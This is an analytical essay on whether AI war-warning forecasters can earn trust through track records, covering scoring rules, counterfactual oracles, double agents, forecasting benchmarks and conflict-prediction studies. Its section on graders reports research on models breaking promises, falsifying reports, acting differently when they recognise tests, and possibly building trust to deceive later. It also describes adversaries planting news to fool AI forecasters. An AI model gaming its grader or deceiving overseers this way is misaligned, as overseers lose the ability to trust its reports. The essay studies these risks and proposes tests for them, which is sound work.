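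Changing the scoring rule helps only in limited cases. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design a rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as we like, provided that a small change in the forecast never has a large effect on the outcome. That condition fails if leaders mobilise once the forecast passes a threshold. The rule also makes accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might predict well near two thirds and badly near one half. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

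### Forecasts for each possible decision

A more promising approach is to forecast the risk separately for each decision leaders could make. A forecast of "80% if you do nothing and 10% if you mobilise" stays correct whichever option they choose, and it gives them the information they wanted.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that forecasts conditional on a decision can be correct even when a single forecast can't, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through that decision. For example, if a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, there may be no correct forecast of the number of cases. But there can be a correct pair of forecasts, one with distancing and one without.

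War may not meet this requirement, because the attacker can read the forecast too. An attacker might be encouraged to learn that its target's own system gives an 80% chance of war if the target does not mobilise, or it might conclude that it has lost the advantage of surprise. Keeping the forecast secret would help, but a government may want to publish a warning to deter the attack or rally allies, which would make the forecast harder to score.

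Even with perfect secrecy, leaders can choose only one option, so nobody sees what would have happened under the others. A forecaster can exploit this to improve its score. Suppose it believes that the risk of war is 30% if leaders mobilise and 95% if they wait. If it reports both risks truthfully, they mobilise, and its expected Brier score is 0.21. If it instead claims that mobilising would make war certain, they wait, and its correct forecast of 95% gets a better expected score of 0.0475. War very probably follows, and nobody can test the false claim about mobilising.

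Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues showed that solving it requires the decision-maker to give every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts say, and to divide the score by the probability it had given the chosen option. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being picked, and the mark is divided by that chance, students expect the same grade as if the assistant marked everything.

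So leaders who plan to mobilise with 99% probability must not mobilise the other 1% of the time, and scores from those rare cases are multiplied by 100. This makes the scores very noisy. For an honest forecast of an 80% chance of war if leaders do not mobilise, the ordinary Brier score has a standard deviation of 0.24 when they never mobilise. When they mobilise 99% of the time, the weighted score has a standard deviation of 2.88, so it would take 144 times as many warnings to estimate the average score equally well.

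Chen and colleagues also offer a method without randomness, in which a single expert is asked only which action to take and is rewarded according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. Boeken and colleagues add a small accuracy score to this type of reward, so that the expert also has a reason to give correct probabilities. Rewarding the expert for outcomes aligns it with the government's goals, if the government can put numbers on them, but still produces no evidence about the options that leaders turned down.

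### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding some of the answers. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. The oracle produces a forecast.
2. A random draw, with a small probability, triggers an "erasure". Nobody sees the forecast, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it.
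3. Otherwise the oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the forecast.

The oracle receives its score as a reward if its answer is erased before anyone reads it, and receives zero otherwise, so it can't gain by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody sees its answer, and a proper scoring rule rewards it for doing so honestly.

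Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company was on course for a profit of 6 and people read a forecast of 6, it made 7.8. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on forecasts that people read did not, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw its forecasts.

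This apparent defect is an advantage for war warning. In both opening examples, the counterfactual oracle would give 80%, the risk if nobody hears the warning. Peace after mobilisation wouldn't count against the oracle, because its forecast didn't cover that case.

Even when one forecast is hidden, however, leaders may still see others. Suppose a government has two such oracles and mobilises if either gives a probability of 50% or more. If the first gives 80%, the second should give 10%, because the first one's warning will probably work even if the second one's answer stays hidden. Both would answer their questions correctly, but to the leaders they would seem to contradict each other. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. A government would have to hide all its oracles' answers together, and even then the forecasts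 would be for a world in which human analysts kept giving warnings.

### What a withheld warning costs

Both the counterfactual oracle and the scoring rule of Chen and colleagues require a government to leave some randomly chosen dangers unanswered. If the risk of war is 80% without mobilisation and 10% with it, thirty unanswered cases would lead to about 24 wars, of which mobilising would have prevented 21. Leaving dangers unanswered less often would spread these wars over a longer time but wouldn't reduce the number per scored case. If the government left 1% of crises unanswered, it would take about 3,000 crises to produce thirty scored cases, far more than any government will face.

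Most of the hidden forecasts would fall on quiet days, when hiding them does little harm. But measuring the hit rate requires hiding forecasts before attacks, when doing so is indefensible.

A compromise that hides only low forecasts and always releases high ones brings back an incentive to misreport. If scores are positive rewards, an oracle that estimates an 80% risk gets nothing for reporting it but might get something for reporting 49%. If scores are penalties, the oracle can avoid them all by always giving a high forecast.

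Erasures also create a security risk. An attacker who learned when the government was ignoring its warning system would know when to strike, so the random draws would need as much protection as the forecasts.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which the erasures happen only inside the AI's model of the world. The AI predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but people read every answer. That removes the ethical problem, but real outcomes can't test the forecasts because the condition they assume never occurs. A government would have to trust the AI's model without the track record that was supposed to justify that trust.

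### Where honest scoring is affordable

These methods are more practical for questions where a missing forecast does little harm, such as how many aircraft will approach a border next week or whether a routine exercise will end on time. A government could withhold half of those forecasts and collect hundreds of scored cases in a year.

Very short forecasts are another option. Boeken and colleagues note that some Covid-19 forecasters predicted only over periods too short for new health measures to have much effect on the numbers. A system could similarly predict the next few hours of a crisis, when it is too late for leaders to change much. But strategic warning has to come early enough to act on, so these forecasts would test a different skill from the one a government needs.

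Sealed forecasts could cover the longer periods. While a government continues to rely on its existing analysts, the developer of a new system could give encrypted forecasts to an outside body, which would open them only once the outcomes were known. The forecasts couldn't influence anybody, and the government would keep its existing warnings. The scores would show how well the system predicts events given those warnings and the responses to them, which is less than a government would like to know. If the analysts' warning prevented an attack, for example, a sealed forecast of 10% would score well even though the risk without any warning was 80%.

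Sealing forecasts also becomes harder to justify as a system's record improves. If a system has forecast well for several years and then estimates a 90% risk of war, keeping that forecast sealed means withholding a warning that there is some reason to believe.

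## Sources that are reliable until the stakes are high

A double agent (a spy who secretly works for the other side) can build an excellent track record by reporting accurately on small matters for years, so that a later lie about something important will be believed. Better scoring wouldn't expose the agent beforehand, because the reports would contain no errors to score.

### When a lie is worth telling

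In *The rational timing of surprise*, Axelrod (1979) described resources that a government can use to surprise another, including double agents, cracked codes, new weapons and sudden changes in a familiar military routine. Using one of these usually risks revealing it, so the government has to decide whether to use it now or keep it for something more important.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways into an enemy's computers. It works like this for a double agent. Each year the agent's controllers see how much they could gain from a lie, s, but don't know what later years will offer. If the agent lies, the enemy still trusts the agent next year with probability S. If the agent tells the truth, that probability is P, which is higher but usually below 1, because the enemy may discover the agent anyway. A gain next year is worth a fraction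 w of the same gain now, and V is the value of having a trusted agent. The controllers can then expect

s + wSV from a lie

wPV from the truth

so a lie pays only if

s > w(P − S)V

The agent therefore stays honest while the gain from one betrayal is below the value of being trusted later.

Suppose the controllers are about to start a war in 2% of years, and a lie would gain them 500 in those years but only 1 in an ordinary year. Let w and P both be 95%, and let a lie always expose the agent. An agent kept for the war is then worth about 87 to the controllers, and they benefit from lying only when the gain exceeds about 78. Lying at the first opportunity would gain them only about 11 on average.

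In ordinary years, the stakes are far below the threshold for deception, so a patient double agent reports as truthfully as a loyal agent. An accurate report is equally likely from either, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand of them don't change the odds that an agent is a patient double agent rather than a loyal one. They only rule out double agents who would have lied over smaller stakes.

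Axelrod and Iliev found that it is better to wait when using the resource would probably expose it, when it lasts well unused, and when the stakes are occasionally very large. War is an extreme case of this last condition. In their example, the roll of a die sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6, and using the resource halves its chance of surviving the year. If an unused resource has only a 10% chance of lasting another year, its owner should use it on any roll. If it is certain to last, the owner should wait for a 4 or more. If the stakes also double with each number, so that a 6 is worth 32, the owner should wait for a 5 or more.

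Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) examines how someone decides whether to trust a source whose motives are hidden. The source becomes credible only by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Salonen and Wiberg's *Reputation Pays* (1987), summarising Sobel, points out that this gives an enemy a reason to behave like a friend until it is time to exploit the trust it has built. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how governments exploit an intelligence source over time, also note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in such models.

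Accurate reports are better evidence of a source's loyalty when the information is valuable, because an enemy would give away something valuable only in the hope of a larger gain later. If a source told the truth when a lie would have gained an enemy 50, the source is not working for an enemy who would lie for less than 50. The truth most damaging to the enemy is therefore better evidence of loyalty than the number of accurate reports. A government can rely on a source in small matters first and gradually rely on it more, which exposes early any enemy who would lie for a small gain. But if it has never relied on the source in a matter as large as a war, it can't tell from even a long record how the source would behave in one. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large.

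### The Normandy deception

For much of the Second World War, the British security service MI5 controlled nearly all of Germany's spies in Britain. John Masterman, who chaired the committee that supervised their reports, described the method in *The Double-Cross System* (1972). The agents earned German trust with true information that would do little damage, and the British saved them for a large deception that might expose them all.

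The most important of MI5's double agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard code-named Garbo, who claimed to run a network of sub-agents but had invented all of them. In November 1942 he wrote to the Germans that Allied forces were on their way to North Africa. The letters were postmarked before the landings, but MI5 made sure they arrived afterwards. The Germans regretted the delay and praised the reports.

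Early on June 6, 1944, Pujol's radio operator tried to warn the Germans of the invasion of France. The Allies had approved the warning because it would arrive too late to do much harm, and the German station in Madrid didn't answer for hours. On June 9 Pujol reported that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. German forces stayed around Calais for weeks, waiting for an army that did not exist.

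If Pujol had been a forecaster, both his warnings of real landings would have counted as hits. They were accurate but came too late to be useful, so a track record for strategic warning needs to include when each warning arrived.

*Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) treats the deception as a puzzle for game theory. The Allies also put a fake invasion force in the Thames Estuary for the Germans to see. Because the two sides had opposed interests, any information that helped the Germans would have hurt the Allies, so the Allies had no reason to provide it. In equilibrium the Germans should have ignored the display, yet it seems to have worked. Crawford admits that the history was much more complicated than this model. One complication is that the Germans thought Pujol was working for them. They could discount what an enemy displayed, but his reports seemed to come from a friend with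 a good record.

Suppose the Germans initially thought Calais and Normandy equally likely, a loyal agent would name the right place 80% of the time, and a double agent would always name the wrong one. If the agent is certainly loyal, a report of Calais raises the probability of Calais from 50% to 80%. If there is a 90% chance that the agent is loyal, the report raises it to 72%. If that chance is only 50%, the report lowers it to 40% and so becomes evidence for Normandy. The report's value therefore depends on the agent's loyalty, which harmless reports could not establish.

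It is hard to say how much Pujol's reputation contributed, because his report confirmed what many German commanders already believed. They considered Calais a likely target because it is the shortest crossing, and they overestimated how many divisions the Allies had.

### When an adversary knows what the system watches

An AI warning system can mislead a government in the same way, even without a motive to do so, if an adversary learns what information the system uses.

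An adversary can feed an AI warning system false material, as Brenner warns. For example, a language-model forecaster that searches the news might find planted articles about a troop withdrawal. The adversary can also keep its preparations out of every source the system reads.

Staged exercises are subtler because the evidence is real. Suppose large troop build-ups precede 90% of attacks but happen in only 5% of quiet years. A build-up then has a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises a 1% probability of attack to about 15%. If the adversary holds enough exercises that build-ups happen in 45% of quiet years, the ratio falls to 2, and a build-up raises the probability only to about 2%. Egypt's repeated build-ups before October 1973 had a similar effect on Israeli analysts. A model that learned from the exercises would be right to lower its forecasts, and its score would improve, but it would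 give less warning of a real attack.

An adversary who can see the system's forecasts, which is easiest when they are published, can also attack when it gives no warning. If the system detects preparations for 80% of attacks, an attacker who can't see its forecasts has a 20% chance of going undetected. An attacker who can see them, and has time to wait, can prepare repeatedly and attack only when the system misses the preparations. The hit rate against that attacker could be close to zero, even though the system is no worse at detecting preparations than before.

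Axelrod suggested that better observation may increase the potential for surprise and deception. AI could have this effect if governments become more willing to act on the absence of a warning because the system reads far more than any analyst.

A way of fooling the system is the kind of resource that Axelrod and Iliev describe. It might last a long time, since in their example from software, people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the vulnerabilities in two web browsers over three years. Using it to hide preparations for an attack would probably expose it, because the victim would investigate why the system gave no warning. Both are reasons to save it for a war.

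Frequent updates to the model make it riskier for an adversary to save a trick for later. In the earlier example, if the chance that an unused trick still works a year later falls from 95% to 50%, the threshold for using it drops from 78 to about 9. The adversary then has more reason to use it on a smaller matter, where being fooled does the government less harm and may reveal the flaw. Axelrod and Iliev think the attackers behind Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, faced similar pressure. The worm relied on four unknown software flaws and was therefore unlikely to stay usable for long, and the attackers apparently used it as soon as they could. However, Axelrod and Iliev applied their model after the fact, so the case is only modest support for it.

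Planted reports, concealment and staged exercises have all deceived human analysts, and they could also deceive an AI warning system that relies on the same information. There appears to be no public case of a government deceiving one in these ways.

### When the system has learned to please its grader

A system's training can also make it unreliable. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often automatic, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards instead of what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that shares the developers' aims, so good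 scores can't distinguish them.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy's style followed what it believed about the grader, the model was reward-seeking. The documents described the preferences but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

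The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little over training.

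Another experiment is closer to the problem of trust. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents set a grader that rewarded completing the task against leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
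| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it was trained on any documents, so the 87% is close to its normal behaviour. The 9% is more revealing, because someone who tested only the copy that believed its grader rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise nearly every time. A second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern.

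This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it comes from one training run. The tasks were mostly short programming problems, and OpenAI never released these versions of o3. There is also some evidence from released models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

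Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as the more likely test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that did. When the prompt openly set a grader's preference against a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common this behaviour is.

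A forecaster that aimed only at a high score would be harmless on most questions, because a proper scoring rule rewards it for reporting its actual probability estimate. It would become a problem when the score rewards something other than accuracy. If human graders prefer measured language, for instance, the forecaster may learn to sound calm.

A war that destroyed the grader would be the extreme case. Say the probability of such a war is q and the system announces p. Nobody scores the forecast if the war happens, so the expected Brier penalty is

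(1 − q)p²

This is smallest at p = 0, whatever q is. A system that optimized only its score would therefore assign zero probability to the war that most needs a warning, and it could still have a perfect record on every other question.

Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that pursue a high score for its own sake from models that pursue it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to themselves. Only the second kind would have a reason to build up trust and exploit it later, as a double agent does. The researchers can't tell the two kinds apart with their experiments.

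### Telling an honest system from a patient deceiver

There is no direct evidence that any deployed AI forecaster is waiting for a crisis to deceive its users. An honest system would produce the same record as one that was waiting to deceive, so the record is not evidence for either. The same suspicion applies to any human analyst who has never faced a war, and governments still rely on analysts. To act on the suspicion, a government needs to estimate how likely deception is and how much its decision depends on the forecaster being honest.

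In the example from the first section, the system caught 80% of attacks, and a government could safely drop a standing precaution after an all-clear if that hit rate was above about 55%. Any chance that an adversary or the system's own training would keep it from warning of this particular attack lowers the hit rate in proportion. The rate stays above 55% as long as that chance is below 31%, so even a fairly serious suspicion would not change the decision. But if the precaution cost half as much, the government could tolerate a chance of only about 3%. Deception therefore matters most when a government gives up a cheap protection against a very large loss because of an all-clear.

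Tests on which honest and deceptive systems would behave differently can settle the matter, but more forecasts of the same kind won't. To test for reward-seeking, developers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by training one copy of a forecaster to believe that its graders favour low probabilities of war and another to believe that they favour high ones. Both copies would also learn that the government wants accuracy and would get the same evidence about a possible war. If the forecaster is honest, the two copies should give nearly the same probability.

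If an honest system passes such a test 95% of the time and a reward-seeker passes 40% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that a system is a reward-seeker from 20% to about 10%. Routine forecasts with a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave it at 20%, no matter how many there were. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers suggested that the method might also detect secret loyalties, but they had not explored this.

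The test could stop working as models improve. Højmark and colleagues warn that an advanced model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs, and then hide its real preferences. If the test doesn't detect reward-seeking, the reason may also be that the documents didn't influence the model enough. Inspecting the model's stated reasons may help, but a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them.

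To check for deception by an outside adversary, the government can run the forecast again without the sources that the adversary could have written or staged. If the probability of war is 1% with the adversary's news reports and 15% without them, the low estimate depends on those reports, and analysts know to investigate them. The difference doesn't prove deception, because honest reports of a withdrawal would also lower the estimate. The check works best if the system also has sources that the adversary doesn't know about or can't easily falsify.

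## Whether accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to the outbreak of war

A forecaster can build a track record on questions other than war. AI forecasters answer thousands of questions about elections, prices, company results and diplomacy, and most of the outcomes are known within months. If forecasting is largely one general skill, a government could measure that skill on these questions and then rely on the forecaster when a war threatens.

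The strongest case for track records is that ordinary questions are numerous enough to test a system's probabilities, while wars are too rare. For a war between two particular states, it would take about 228 years to distinguish a yearly probability of 3% from one of 1%. But if a system gives a probability of 1% on each of 1,500 unrelated questions, about 15 of the events will happen if it is right, and about 45 if the true probability is 3%. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large, so a developer could find out within a year or two whether the system's 1% forecasts are accurate on such questions. The test would not show whether a 1% forecast is as reliable for a war as for a merger.

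### How the best systems score

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI forecasters ("bots") with professional human forecasters ("Pros") in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions. Ten Pros forecast 99 of the same questions, and the bots did not see their answers. Metaculus chose ten leading bots by their results on the other questions, then compared their combined forecasts with those of the Pros.

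For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two teams' forecasts. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros gave the actual outcome a higher probability. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average for each season. The last column converts it into a likelihood ratio, which is approximate because Metaculus scores numeric questions slightly differently:

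| Season | Bot team's average score | Likelihood ratio per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 0.89 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 0.91 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 0.84 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 0.82 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.99 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 1.00 |

Ordinary questions can quickly reveal a difference in accuracy between two forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, an average score of −20.03 over 93 questions amounted to a likelihood ratio of roughly 100 million to one in favour of the Pros.

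A year later the gap had almost disappeared. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a lead at least as large as the Pros' summer lead 93.5% of the time. The teams could still differ in skill, since the 95% interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Individual Pros also still have an edge, as four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, open to people and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a bot won, and others came second and fifth. However, luck can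 strongly affect the rankings with so few questions. Only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten partway through the summer.

ForecastBench, the other main comparison, measures AI systems against superforecasters, people who have proved exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. In tests of whether the systems were as accurate as the superforecasters, the best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. Statisticians usually reject equality only when the p-value is below 0.05.

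This comparison relies on a small, old set of human forecasts. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of ForecastBench, that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024. Of the questions they answered from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, 57 have resolved. The AI systems answered different questions later, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

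Claims of parity with superforecasters have also been premature before. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking in March 2026, and that three had dropped below them by April. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result. By July, though, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on the same ranking.

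The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close, although he has since started working with Preseen. FutureEval, the Cups and ForecastBench use different questions and different people, and the best AI systems perform about as well as top human forecasters on all three.

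### What the questions ask

Software generates half of ForecastBench's questions by filling in templates with data on share prices, economic statistics, Wikipedia pages, weather and conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks language models may have an advantage here, because these questions mostly require looking up data and working out base rates. The conflict questions use ACLED's counts. A typical one is whether a country will have more battles or protests in a month than its monthly average over the past year.

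Forecasting benchmarks contain few questions about armed conflict. For *When Do Language Models Add Value*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) assembled 4,974 resolved questions from ForecastBench's sources and similar ones, and 72 of them, or 1.4%, came from ACLED, a database of conflict events. FutureEval covers geopolitics and nuclear risks among many other subjects, but the typical examples Metaculus gives are how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. The spring Cup included a question on whether the United States would attack Iran. At a rate of one such question in fifty, a record of 29 new wars would require well over a thousand resolved questions, and far more if most of the feared wars didn't happen.

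Time horizons are also short. Every question in the spring FutureEval tournament resolved between January and May. Skill helps with longer forecasts. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicting 60 days ahead. But a government deciding whether to build up its forces needs a forecast for several years.

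The other half of ForecastBench's questions come from markets and forecasting platforms. The institute regards these as the better test of judgement because they often concern novel, one-off events. However, the question set includes the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a forecaster could simply copy it. Dominus calculated what copying would earn. ForecastBench's index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for difficulty, so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one that always says 50% gets about 50:

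| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Cassi AI scored 26.6 points more than it would have by always saying 50%, and copying the price would have gained it about 21 of those points. A good forecaster might independently reach a number close to the price, so the resemblance doesn't prove copying. But the score can't show how well the system would have done without the price.

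Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market price on the day the forecasts were due. 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly unfair because the question set did not include that price. Without the correction, Cassi AI and the superforecasters did significantly better than the price, and Dominus argues that they don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. The best systems therefore probably add some information to the market price, though most do not.

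Market prices are most likely to exist for dangers that many people are already discussing, so a government worried about an attack that hardly anyone expects would have no price to give the system. FutureEval is more reassuring on this point, because the bots had to match the Pros without seeing the Pros' forecasts, although they could look for market prices elsewhere.

There is also some evidence that AI is most useful where few people are forecasting. Tiwari and colleagues combined the forecasts of four openly available language models with those of markets, crowds and statistical models. The best language model had a Brier score of 0.095, worse than the 0.076 of the existing forecasts, but adding the language models still improved on the existing forecasts by about 3%. The combination gave the language models a weight of about 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest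 participants, and about 0.03 in the quarter with the most. So a model might help more with an obscure border dispute than with an election that thousands of people are betting on. The benefit roughly halved when the models were given the existing forecast first, which is a reason for governments to get an AI's estimate before showing it their analysts' view.

### Continuing wars and new ones

Even a record made up entirely of conflict forecasts may be weak evidence of an ability to predict new wars. Suppose 20 of 100 countries are at war this year. Each war has a 90% chance of continuing into next year, and each peaceful country has a 1% chance of a new war. A rule that always predicts no change will miss every new war but still catch, on average, 18 of next year's 18.8 wars, a hit rate of 96%.

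Countries that have recently had a conflict are likely to have another, so a model can predict many outbreaks from a country's history. "The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention" (Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, 2022) examines outbreaks in countries that have long been peaceful, where that history gives no warning. Mueller and Rauh summarised more than four million newspaper articles by topic and trained a statistical model on how the mix of topics changed. The news data improved predictions in these cases. New wars are therefore partly predictable, but much less so than the continuation of old ones. Mueller and Rauh also argued that forecasts with many false alarms can be worth acting on if prevention costs little compared with war.

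VIEWS, the Norwegian and Swedish forecasting project, has held two competitions for conflict models. In the first, teams forecast changes in the number of deaths in African conflicts from October 2020 to March 2021, and an average of the entries did better than the typical entry. In the second, they forecast a probability distribution over the number of deaths. Neither competition tested the prediction of new wars separately, so a team could score well in either by predicting the course of existing wars.

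Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme told The Economist that his team finds only three publicly available conflict-forecasting models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only where fighting is already under way. For the onset of a new conflict, he said, all models appear unreliable. He thinks the data often leave out what sets off a crisis. For example, a rise in inequality might matter less than a change in how people see it. This is one user's opinion, without a published score to support it, but he uses the forecasts for crisis work and has no obvious reason to understate their value.

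### Language models and escalation

The largest recent test of language models on conflict also mainly covers places that are already violent. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) collected 1,628 monthly cases from 22 countries to test predictions of whether deaths over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of the recent level. Nemkova compared two language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, with simpler methods on 660 of the later cases, 132 of which were escalations. Nemkova gave the language models only the country's name and the dates, and gave a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, eleven facts about recent violence but not the country's name.

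The likelihood ratios in this table follow from Nemkova's published hit rates and precision:

| Method | Escalations caught, out of 132 | Warnings that were right | Likelihood ratio of a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always warn | 132 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Warn if deaths are already rising | 43 | 29% | 1.6 |
| Logistic regression | 78 | 30% | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 110 | 24% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 25% | 1.3 |

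The language models mostly sorted countries into dangerous and safe. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries with little English-language news coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted none in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023. When Nemkova added the number of violent events in each of three earlier months, GPT-4o got worse. It caught 24 escalations, and only 16% of its warnings were right, below the 20% expected from random warnings.

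Both models date from 2024 and had no access to news, so their results are weak evidence about today's systems, which search for current information. The regression's result is less dated. The regression had data on recent violence, but its warnings still had a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, compared with 21 for Finley's tornado warnings. This suggests that the recent course of a war doesn't help much in predicting the next month, although a forecaster with access to news and diplomatic reporting might do better.

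Nemkova also found that English-language media published 224 times as many articles per violent event about Israel as about Myanmar. A general record could hide this unevenness, because most forecasting questions are about places that the news covers well.

Newer work is no closer to testing forecasts of the outbreak of war. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (2026) tests forecasts of whether deaths will jump in the next two weeks in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, all of which already had armed conflicts. It classes only 29 of its 310 test cases as predictable from recent momentum, and 116 as deceptive because momentum dipped just beforehand.

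### The opening of the Iran war

The American and Israeli strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026 gave researchers a rare chance to test how current models handle the start of a war. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments from February 27 to March 6. For each moment, they gave five models the news articles published up to then and asked several questions, 42 in all. The war began after the models' training data ended, so they couldn't have memorised what happened.

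On the eve of the strikes, the models' estimates of the probability of a direct American attack on Iranian territory ranged from 75% to 90%. The highest came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose explanation was that the United States had assembled so large a force that withdrawing it without a result would damage American credibility. GPT-5.4 gave 75%, but when the researchers asked separately about the chance that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy before military action, it answered 60%.

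These forecasts were good and would have been useful in a real crisis, but they have several weaknesses as evidence about warning. The build-up was public and the attack came a day later, so little time was left to act. The United States and Israel had also bombed Iran in June 2025, so this was closer to a renewed conflict than to a war between countries at peace. The study selected a crisis that ended in war and included no similar build-ups that did not lead to war, so it can't show whether the models would have forecast 80% for those too. A correct forecast of 80% has a likelihood ratio of 2 against a sceptic who gave the attack 40%.

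Some later information may also have reached the models. One answer on whether Iran would retaliate already lists Iranian missile strikes on American bases.

The same models did badly on a rarer event. After the damage to Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, Li and colleagues asked whether Iran was likely to withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments. The models' scores imply probabilities from 66% to 95%, but Iran had not withdrawn by the end of the period the researchers checked. Only one country, North Korea, has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The models seem to have given more weight to the dramatic recent events than to that history, though the few weeks covered were a short time for such a decision.

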